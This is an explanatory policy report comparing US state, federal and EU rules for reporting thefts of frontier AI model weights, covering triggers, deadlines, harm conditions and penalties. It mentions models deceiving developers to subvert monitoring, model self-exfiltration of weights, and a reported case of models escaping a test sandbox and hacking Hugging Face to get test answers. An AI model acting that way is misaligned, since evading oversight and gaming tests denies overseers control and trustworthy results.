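# Reporting deadlines and awareness standards for frontier model weight breaches

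## What a weight breach is and which rules require a report

The weights of an AI model are the numbers produced by training, which developers of the most capable models store in very large files. Anyone who obtains a complete copy of those files can run the model without the developer's consent. Since 2025, lawmakers in three US states, members of Congress and the European Commission have drawn up rules for developers to report certain weight breaches to a public authority within a fixed time. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European rule is a voluntary code under a binding statute, and the two federal texts are bills. The deadlines for a first report under these rules range from 72 hours to 15 days, and they do not all start from the same moment.

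### Weights, copies and three kinds of breach

Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to improve its outputs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps turn the model's inputs into outputs. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to produce the answer. The program that does this arithmetic is fairly short, and what the model has learned is stored in the weights.

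A copy of the weights is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, defines weights accordingly, as the internal values "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of a model. The files are large but portable. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

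A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. A company that offers its model over the internet can close accounts, filter requests or withdraw the model. These controls don't affect a copy on someone else's machines, because that copy never has to contact the developer. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but a developer has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. The police might seize a drive, but they could hardly rule out another copy, which would work just as well.

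A weight breach is unauthorized access to model weights, modification of them, or exfiltration. The US state laws and the broader of the two federal bills list all three.

Unauthorized access means that someone without permission has reached the files, whether or not they took anything. Examples include an employee opening a storage folder outside their clearance and an intruder logging in with a stolen credential and looking around. Modification means that someone changes the files where they are, for instance by training the model to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase. The danger then lies in the copy that the developer keeps using. Exfiltration means copying data out of the developer's systems without permission. A developer can end unauthorized access by revoking the credential, and can undo a modification by restoring a clean backup (if it knows which backup is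 clean), but it has no comparable remedy for exfiltration.

Rules use different terms for weight breaches, which matters when comparing them. The glossary to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with the most advanced models, has an entry for "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The entry covers "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, so access alone may count as exfiltration. It includes transfers by the model itself as well as by an outsider.

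In distillation, someone queries a model through its ordinary interface and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the model's behavior, but it falls outside the definitions and rules above because no weights leave the developer's systems.

### The five parts of a reporting rule

Two rules that allow the same number of days can still produce reports weeks apart, because the number of days is only one of a rule's five parts. The reportable event is what must have happened. The trigger is the event or state of knowledge that starts the reporting clock, and the reporting window is the time allowed between the trigger and the first report. The other two parts are the report's recipient and its content.

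California's SB 53 shows how they fit together. Its reportable event is a "critical safety incident", a term with four branches:

- a weight breach "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
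- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first branch covers weights and applies only if the breach led to injury or death. The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. The reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report.

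The other American texts reuse much of California's definition. The four branches in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) match California's word for word. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* reports that New York's definition is identical too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as one regulatory template. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the term "critical safety incident" and the reference to access, modification and exfiltration, but leaves out the words about death and injury.

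New York's reporting deadline is triggered differently from California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the clock either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the second trigger.

### The regimes compared

The table gives each regime as it applies to a weight breach. The words in quotation marks are the operative words of each text.

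| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | Window | Must the breach cause harm? | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days | Yes: death or bodily injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | "a determination", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | Yes: death or bodily injury | 24 hours, same condition |
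| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | Yes: death or bodily injury | 24 hours, same condition |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | None stated in the five-day rule | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
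| FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) | Bill of July 2026; not law | "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | No | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | Bill of June 2026; not law | "knows, or reasonably believes" | 7 days | No; attempted theft with a credible prospect of success also counts | Expedited report for imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm; Secretary of Commerce to set the time |

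Signatories keep to the five-day European deadline "save in exceptional circumstances". Moran's bill would allow at most seven days for the first report, and the Secretary of Commerce could require it sooner.

### Whom each regime binds

The three state laws place the reporting duty on every "frontier developer", defined as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The duty applies regardless of revenue. The statutes also define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. This category matters for penalties.

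Gluck notes two limits in New York's law that California's lacks. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts accredited universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. In Illinois, the duty to report incidents takes effect with the Act in January 2027, a year before large developers there must publish a safety framework.

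The European code binds only the companies that sign it, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The five-day deadline for reporting a weight breach comes from the code, not the Act. Following the code is one accepted way to meet the Act's requirement, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

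The Act presumes systemic risk once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement attached to the European Commission text, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The FRONTIER bill would require all frontier developers to report incidents, as the states do. Its higher tiers for larger firms concern audits and outside verification. Moran's bill has no computing threshold. Instead, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set thresholds by regulation and designate the models and developers covered, so the bill itself doesn't specify which companies it would reach.

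### Who receives the reports, and what goes into them

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, they report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they report to both the Attorney General and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single body. All three states also accept reports from the public. They exempt developers' reports from public-records requests, but officials may share them with other parts of government, including federal agencies in the case of California and Illinois.

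The 24-hour reports may go to a different recipient than other reports. The state laws require a developer facing an imminent danger to notify whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which may be the police, but under the FRONTIER bill the recipient must be a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction.

Signatories of the European code report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI regulation, and where applicable to national authorities. Under both federal bills, reports would go to the Department of Commerce. The FRONTIER bill would direct them to an Under Secretary for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Moran's bill would direct them to the Secretary, who would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

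The European first report is by far the longest. A signatory gives the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of the model's role, its own response so far, and any recommendations for the authorities. It may mark items as not yet known. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission issued a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

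Moran's bill would require the report closest in content to an ordinary computer-security report. The report would state, as far as the developer knows at the time, when it discovered the relevant information, any known or suspected attacker, the route of attack and the safeguard that failed. The developer would have to file supplemental reports as material facts emerged. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, except to enforce the reporting duty.

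### What late reporting can cost

New York's penalty provision, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), sets penalties according to severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same limits. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Gluck. In each state, the attorney general must bring a civil action to collect.

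All three penalty provisions apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold is legally required to report but cannot be fined under these provisions.

The federal bills would be harsher than the New York and Illinois provisions, mainly because their penalties can accrue daily, while the state penalties do not. The FRONTIER bill would fine frontier developers of any size up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Moran's bill would allow up to $2 million per day. If a missing report counts as a continuing violation, a ten-day delay could cost up to $10 million under the FRONTIER bill and $20 million under Moran's.

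The European code carries no fines of its own, but the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the underlying duty in the AI Act. Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Where the federal proposals stand

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida introduced the FRONTIER bill on July 23, 2026, with Democratic cosponsors. The bill aims, among other things, to replace differing state rules with a uniform national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee the day it was introduced. In September it was still pending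 in Energy and Commerce.

That month, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. It is unconfirmed whether either reporting bill has moved since the elections. Both will lapse if they do not pass before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce them.

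In practice, a federal law would not automatically displace the state deadlines, but officials in California, New York and Illinois may designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to their own, or stricter. A developer can then comply with the state law by following the federal standard. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, sent at the same time. In Illinois, the federal regime must also require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states do not have this condition.

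## Whether theft alone must be reported, or only theft that leads to harm

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that discovers someone has copied its entire frontier model does not have to file an incident report unless the theft has led to death or bodily injury. Under both federal bills, the theft alone would be reportable. In Europe, the Code of Practice lists weight exfiltration as reportable, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. This difference can matter more than the length of the deadline, because the deadline does not start to run until the developer knows of an event that the rule covers.

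### What the developer must know

A developer must report a weight breach to the state only if someone accessed, modified or exfiltrated the weights without permission and this caused death or bodily injury. The developer's records may establish the breach, but evidence of the injury and its cause usually lies outside its systems. Suppose a thief runs a stolen model on private servers and uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer has no record of the thief's prompts, and the people investigating the death may never learn which model wrote the malware. The developer might know about both the theft and the death without any reason to connect them.

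Gomez, Harré and colleagues (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026) describe this as a general weakness of rules that apply only after harm occurs. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied the criteria to ten real incidents and variations on those incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point. They identified a class of incidents in which the developer can see the dangerous event, such as weight exfiltration, but not the harm that follows. None of the ten real incidents was a theft of weights, so the finding about weights rests on reasoning rather than an actual case.

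A minor injury to one person is enough. Property damage and financial loss do not count in the weight-breach branch of the definition, only in the branch for catastrophic harm, where they must exceed $1 billion in a single incident. (Gomez and colleagues mistakenly quote the California condition as including property damage.) If criminals used a stolen model to drain $500 million from bank accounts and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report anything.

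The deception branch requires no injury, so a theft could be reportable under it if the model copied its own weights out of the developer's systems while hiding what it was doing. The episode would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An outside hacker or a disloyal employee could not trigger this branch, because the model itself has to do the deceiving.

A state might also hear of a theft indirectly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and they can be fined for not following it. A company that promised in its framework to tell the state about any theft would therefore have to do so, although nothing requires it to make that promise. California also protects certain safety employees who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These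 employees could report a theft that poses such a danger even when the company doesn't have to.

### Whether access and modification also need a victim

The state definition lists three acts (unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration), followed by their shared object, "the model weights of a frontier model", and the qualifier "that results in death or bodily injury". The qualifier could in theory apply only to exfiltration, since American courts sometimes apply a qualifier at the end of a list to the last item alone. Access and modification would then be reportable without any injury.

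The text does not support that reading well. The qualifier comes after an object that all three acts share, so it is hard to attach it to only one of them. The reading would also leave the qualifier with almost no effect, because nearly every exfiltration begins with unauthorized access, which would be reportable even if it harmed no one.

The legislative record supports the same reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an amendment that limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", which suggests that the condition applies to each category as a whole. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also count three of the four categories as requiring actual harm. The better reading is that all three kinds of weight breach must be reported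 only if they harm someone.

### How the condition entered the state laws

California's legislators narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage. The committee's analysis was for a hearing on September 11, 2025, six days after the last amendments it describes. The analysis lists the harm condition among several changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved the bill. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

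The analysis does not explain why a theft should have to harm someone to be reportable. It describes incident reporting as a way to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that mostly excludes potential harm.

New York's bill initially used a broader definition. The 2025 print of S. 6953-A on the New York State Senate site covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights. To count, an incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through crimes that a model committed with limited human intervention.

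This duty did not cover every theft, so a developer would have had to judge what the thief had obtained and what the model could do with its safeguards removed. But it could have made that judgment from its own logs and test results as soon as it discovered the theft, without waiting to learn whether anyone had been harmed.

A later print, S. 6953-B, became law in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in bill A. 9449, then repealed the 2025 article and substituted one with California's definition. The replacement has the same 72-hour window and reasonable-belief wording as S. 6953-A, but applies them to a much narrower event. It also covers every frontier developer, while S. 6953-A covered only those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models.

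The new definition also no longer mentions inadvertent release, so it less clearly covers a company that publishes its weights by accident.

### The federal bills: any access, attempts and near misses

The FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has no injury condition for weight breaches, so a developer would need to know only about the breach itself for the duty to report to apply. The bill also drops the injury condition for loss of control, which leaves catastrophic harm as the only part of its definition that depends on damage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill's clause overriding state law is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. If the bill passed with that clause, its definition might replace theirs.

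The FRONTIER bill has the opposite weakness to the state laws, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. Suppose an engineer moves to another team, keeps an old password and opens a folder of weights out of curiosity. That is arguably unauthorized access, which the developer would have to report to the federal government within 72 hours even if the engineer copied nothing. The bill would let the Department of Commerce regulate the format and contents of reports, but gives the department no obvious power to exempt trivial incidents.

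Moran's AI Incident Reporting bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers attempts as well as completed breaches. An attempted theft counts if the developer reasonably assesses that it had "a credible prospect of obtaining" the weights. The developer would also have to report "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". Under that wording, evidence is enough to trigger the duty, so a developer could have to report before establishing that a theft took place.

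The bill treats near misses as a separate category. A near miss is an incident that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but was avoided only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, a developer might find that its weight storage had been open to the internet for a week and that, by chance, nobody had accessed it. If the developer's monitoring had blocked an intruder, the episode would not be a near miss, though it might be a reportable attempt.

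Such a wide definition would produce many more reports than the state laws do. The bill would limit the burden by applying only to models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as potentially posing significant risks, and by barring governments from using the reported information to regulate the developer or penalize it for the underlying incident.

### Whether a silent theft counts in Europe

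Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
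- serious harm to property or the environment.

A theft that nobody has yet exploited does not clearly fit any of these. A regulator could argue that the theft is itself serious harm to the developer's property, but the developer still has its own copy of the weights. A regulator could also argue that the theft will lead indirectly to one of the other outcomes, but harm that may come later is not harm the incident has led to. DLA Piper says the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has broadly criticized.

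The Code of Practice is much clearer. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarizes it as giving signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including exfiltration of model weights, and ten days to report a death. The separate deadline for deaths suggests that the drafters did not intend exfiltration to be reportable only if it killed someone.

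A signatory that discovers a silent theft of its weights should therefore report it. Whether a company that has not signed must do so is uncertain, because its duty comes from the Act alone. The same uncertainty could hinder enforcement against a signatory, because the Commission can impose fines only under the Act and would probably have to show that a theft with no known harm was a serious incident.

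Under the European rules, a near miss alone does not require a report. According to act legal, however, a report on a serious incident should include monitoring data that may be connected to it, which can include data on near misses.

The table applies the definitions to five events. The entries in the state column are for breaches caused by an outsider or employee rather than by the model.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER bill | AI Incident Reporting bill | EU Code |
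|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee opens the weight files without permission and copies nothing | No | Yes | Probably | Only if the breach is serious |
| An intruder takes a full copy, with no known victim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's defenses stop an intruder who nearly reaches the weights | No | No | Yes, if the attempt had a credible prospect | Not expressly |
| Criminals use a stolen copy to cause $500 million in damage, with nobody hurt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
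| A stolen copy contributes to a death | Yes, if the breach caused the death | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How California officials have applied the definition

California officials had to apply the definition to an incident in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The hack was aimed at obtaining test answers, not model weights. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed.

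Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Nobody had been injured and the damage was limited, so only the deception branch could apply. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI's was designed to test hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena's reading is therefore closer to the text than that of the public broadcaster KQED, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

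OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the same incident, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

A theft of weights that is not known to have hurt anyone would be an easier case for California officials than the OpenAI incident. They would not need to decide what counts as deception or increased risk, because the definition plainly requires death or injury. The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change, and OpenAI's leadership has called for a stronger law.

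### The case for requiring harm

The clearest official defense of the narrow definition comes from a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, who told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean the state to hear about "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This concern is reasonable because large companies deal with misused passwords and wrongly set permissions all the time, and a small state office could struggle to find the serious cases among hundreds of minor ones.

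A harm condition also offers some legal certainty. Lawyers can apply "death or bodily injury" more easily than New York's earlier test, which would have required them to estimate how much a theft had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

In California, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made related arguments in a joint letter printed in the committee's analysis. They objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million fine is excessive for a possible paperwork error. The printed passages contain no direct defense of the harm condition, but a broader definition would expose developers to those problems more often. The groups also doubted that the state could protect developers' internal risk assessments from criminals and foreign adversaries. A report describing an unfixed weakness would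 be at least as sensitive.

### The case against

The main objection to requiring a report only after harm is that the report comes too late to help. Nobody can recall stolen weights, but a government that learns of a theft early can warn other developers about the method, help investigate and prepare for misuse of the model. Once people have died, the government may already know about the danger. Arnold and Llerena make this point about incident reporting in general, and they list model theft among the events developers should report even when no harm has followed. They also object that the laws require developers to establish complex facts before reporting, though reports are meant to help establish those facts.

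GovAI's first recommendation is to include near misses in mandatory reporting. The brief's summary is mainly about AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but the recommendation would also greatly affect the reporting of weight theft. Where only breaches that injure someone must be reported, a completed theft that has not yet injured anyone is a near miss. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. This would partly address the industry's concern about fines.

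Gomez and colleagues draw on the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They would treat an AI incident the same way if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. Weight theft usually meets the last condition, because the developer sees the breach and someone else sees the harm. Whether severe harm is likely depends on what the model can do and who has taken it. The comparison therefore supports mandatory reporting more strongly for the most capable models than for every model above a computing threshold.

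The argument from legal certainty is also weaker for weight theft than it appears, because it is usually clear whether someone has been injured but much harder to tell whether a stolen model caused the injury. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could truthfully say it had no proof of a connection.

The concern about trivial reports is stronger, particularly for the FRONTIER bill, but a harm condition addresses it poorly because it excludes the theft of an entire model along with the misused password. Legislators could instead set a minimum level of seriousness for unauthorized access and require a report of every confirmed exfiltration. The burden would be modest, since a state report contains only four short items. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if even this would interfere with the response, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details after resolving the incident.

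They also warn that a report has little value if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, and that states often lack the expertise to handle national security threats. This is a reason to send reports of weight theft to the federal government. But until Congress passes one of the bills, no federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report weight theft.

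## What starts the clock: occurrence, discovery, awareness, belief or determination

A developer usually learns of a weight breach in stages: an alert, then an investigation that may take days, then a meeting at which senior staff accept that someone has taken the weights. Any of these could start the reporting clock, and legislators have chosen different ones. Even with the same 72-hour window, the choice of trigger can move a deadline by more than a week.

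### Five possible triggers

Occurrence is the moment when an intruder reaches or copies the weights. If the clock starts then, a developer can't delay it by failing to investigate or putting off a meeting, because the developer's knowledge is irrelevant. But a developer that discovers the breach after the deadline has passed can't comply. None of the six regimes uses occurrence as its trigger. Occurrence works better for events that a company brings about itself. For example, US public companies must generally disclose a major new contract on Form 8-K, a short public filing, within four business days of signing it.

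Reasonable belief usually comes next. It arises when the known facts would justify a competent person in thinking a breach has happened, even without proof. A developer can't delay this trigger by insisting on certainty, but it can delay it by collecting few facts. A company with poor access logs will take longer to reach a reasonable belief than one with good logs. People can also dispute the date on which the evidence became strong enough.

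Discovery means that the developer finds out about the breach, and awareness means that it knows about the breach, whoever found it. The two normally happen together. A developer that first reads about the theft of its model in a newspaper is aware of the theft, and most people would say it has discovered the theft too. Once investigators have confirmed a theft, the company can't stop either clock by withholding a formal decision. But before then, it can investigate slowly and maintain that it has confirmed nothing.

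Under a determination standard, the clock starts when the developer formally concludes that a reportable incident has occurred. Meeting minutes establish the date, and the authorities receive few false alarms. But this trigger is the easiest to postpone, because the developer chooses when to decide.

### One breach, five triggers

Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Monday someone uses an engineer's account to read many weight files, and the developer's monitoring system raises an alert at once. At 9 a.m. on Thursday, investigators confirm that an intruder stole the engineer's password and copied the weights. At 9 a.m. the following Wednesday, a committee of executives formally concludes that a reportable incident has occurred.

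The table gives the deadline for the first report under each trigger, using a 72-hour window throughout. It assumes that the theft alone is reportable and does not apply any general rule that moves a weekend deadline to the next working day. Reasonable belief has two rows because the rules express it in two ways.

| Trigger | When the clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Monday | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
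| Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Monday if the alert was strong enough evidence; Thursday at the latest | Between Thursday and Sunday, 9 a.m. |
| Actually holding a reasonable belief | When the developer first believes, on reasonable grounds, that a breach occurred; probably Thursday at the latest | Between Thursday and Sunday, 9 a.m. |
| Discovery | Thursday | Sunday, 9 a.m. |
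| Awareness | Thursday | Sunday, 9 a.m. |
| Determination | The following Wednesday | Saturday of the second week, 9 a.m. |

The earliest and latest deadlines are nine days apart. The committee accounts for six of those days, because by Thursday the investigators had confirmed everything it needed to know.

The occurrence deadline looks manageable here only because the monitoring system detected the access immediately. If the alert had come three weeks later, that deadline would have passed before anyone at the company knew about the access. The other deadlines would have fallen three weeks later.

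### "Discovering" an incident in California

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The statute defines twelve terms, but not "discovering". In ordinary English, discovering an incident means learning that it happened, not just suspecting it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) likewise describes California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, the clock in the example starts on Thursday.

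The later texts give mixed evidence about what "discovery" means. Legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's law, but they wrote a reasonable-belief trigger for the ordinary deadline and kept "discovers" for the 24-hour one. Courts often presume that different words in the same statute have different meanings, which suggests that discovery requires more than a reasonable belief. But the FRONTIER bill puts its reasonable-belief trigger under the heading "Discovery of a critical safety incident", which suggests that learning enough facts is one way of discovering an incident. None of these texts binds a California court. The ordinary meaning of "discovery" is the safer guide, although a court might be unsympathetic to a company that ignored plain evidence.

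Because of the harm condition, a developer that confirms a theft in March and learns in June that it led to a death has 15 days from the June discovery to report. The harm condition also applies to the reasonable belief standard in New York and Illinois, because the developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

California sets no time limit for confirming a suspected incident. Officials would also struggle to check when the developer discovered it, because the reporting form asks only for the date of the incident. The forms in New York and Illinois also omit the discovery date. If a report arrived in June about a theft in March, it could be on time or two months late, and officials couldn't tell which from the required contents. Moran's bill requires the date of discovery, a small addition that would make any of these deadlines easier to enforce.

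### Awareness of the model's involvement in Europe

Under Measure 9.3 of the European Code of Practice, the five-day reporting period starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A company can therefore know about an incident for some time before the clock starts.

This wording suits most events the measure covers. If a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, the developer may hear about it on the news that day and learn only weeks later that the attackers used its model. The wording suits theft less well, because a stolen model is the target of the breach and may have done nothing to cause it. The natural reading is that a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement when it learns that the intruder reached the weights. If it finds an intruder on its network on Monday and evidence of access to the weight storage on Thursday, the five days run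 from Thursday.

It is less clear whether the signatory must be certain. Measure 9.3 also applies when signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model and the breach are causally linked, so a suspected link is reportable, but the clock still depends on awareness. If awareness required proof, a signatory with a well-founded suspicion would have to report but would have no deadline. It makes more sense to treat the signatory as aware once it has good grounds for the suspicion, which would make the European trigger similar to reasonable belief.

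The code's recital on interpretation supports that reading, since it calls for interpreting the code according to its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A signatory could reply that the drafters must have meant different things by "suspect" and "aware" because they used both in the same sentence.

Any deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it some reason not to look for problems. The code reduces this incentive by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. If criminals openly advertised a stolen model and the developer never checked, it might truthfully deny being aware of the theft, but it would probably have broken the commitment to review these sources. The nearest American equivalent is weaker because state laws require large developers to describe in their safety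 frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but let them choose the method.

The code also requires signatories to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. The Commission could use those records to work out when a company became aware of an incident, which it could not learn from a first report that lists only when the incident started and ended.

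### Facts that justify a belief, and a belief someone holds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text in May, starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has been a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House uses almost identical wording.

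This test is mostly objective. The developer must learn the facts, but nobody there has to draw the right conclusion from them. Suppose a security engineer sees that the weight files went to an unknown server and records the transfer as a network fault. The clock has started if a competent colleague would have recognized a probable theft and the law treats the engineer's knowledge as the company's.

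Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would start its seven-day clock when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The developer must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable. Under the literal wording, the clock doesn't start if staff saw the evidence but failed to understand it, even if they should have understood it. The wording also gives a company a reason to discourage investigators from drawing conclusions, for instance by telling them to write about "anomalies" and never about theft.

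That tactic would not always work. A court could infer a company's belief from its actions, such as canceling every engineer's credentials overnight, hiring outside investigators and briefing the chief executive. Belief would be harder to prove if the staff had simply been careless.

Much of the difference disappears for completed thefts, because the bill makes evidence of exfiltration itself reportable. A developer that knows it has such evidence therefore knows of reportable activity, whether or not it believes a theft occurred.

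An attempted theft, by contrast, counts only once the developer "reasonably assesses" that it could have succeeded. This is in effect a small determination trigger within the definition, and a company that had not finished its assessment could argue that nothing reportable had happened yet. But the bill instructs the Secretary of Commerce to design the reporting rules for cases in which the facts are still incomplete, so the Secretary could discourage companies from delaying reports in this way.

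The objective wording in Illinois and the FRONTIER bill leaves developers open to being judged in hindsight. A large company may receive many similar alerts in a week, nearly all of them harmless. Once investigators have confirmed a theft, the first alert about it looks more significant than it did at the time, and an official could argue that it should have started the clock. A cautious developer will report early and correct the report afterwards, which Illinois expressly allows.

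However, early reporting makes the Illinois report harder to complete. The developer must state why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident when it may have only a reasonable belief that it does, so it would have to describe its reasons as provisional.

### How US securities law limits delay in deciding

US securities law starts the clock when a company determines that an incident is material, and it also limits how long the company may take to decide. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, gives public companies four business days after that determination to disclose a cybersecurity incident. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

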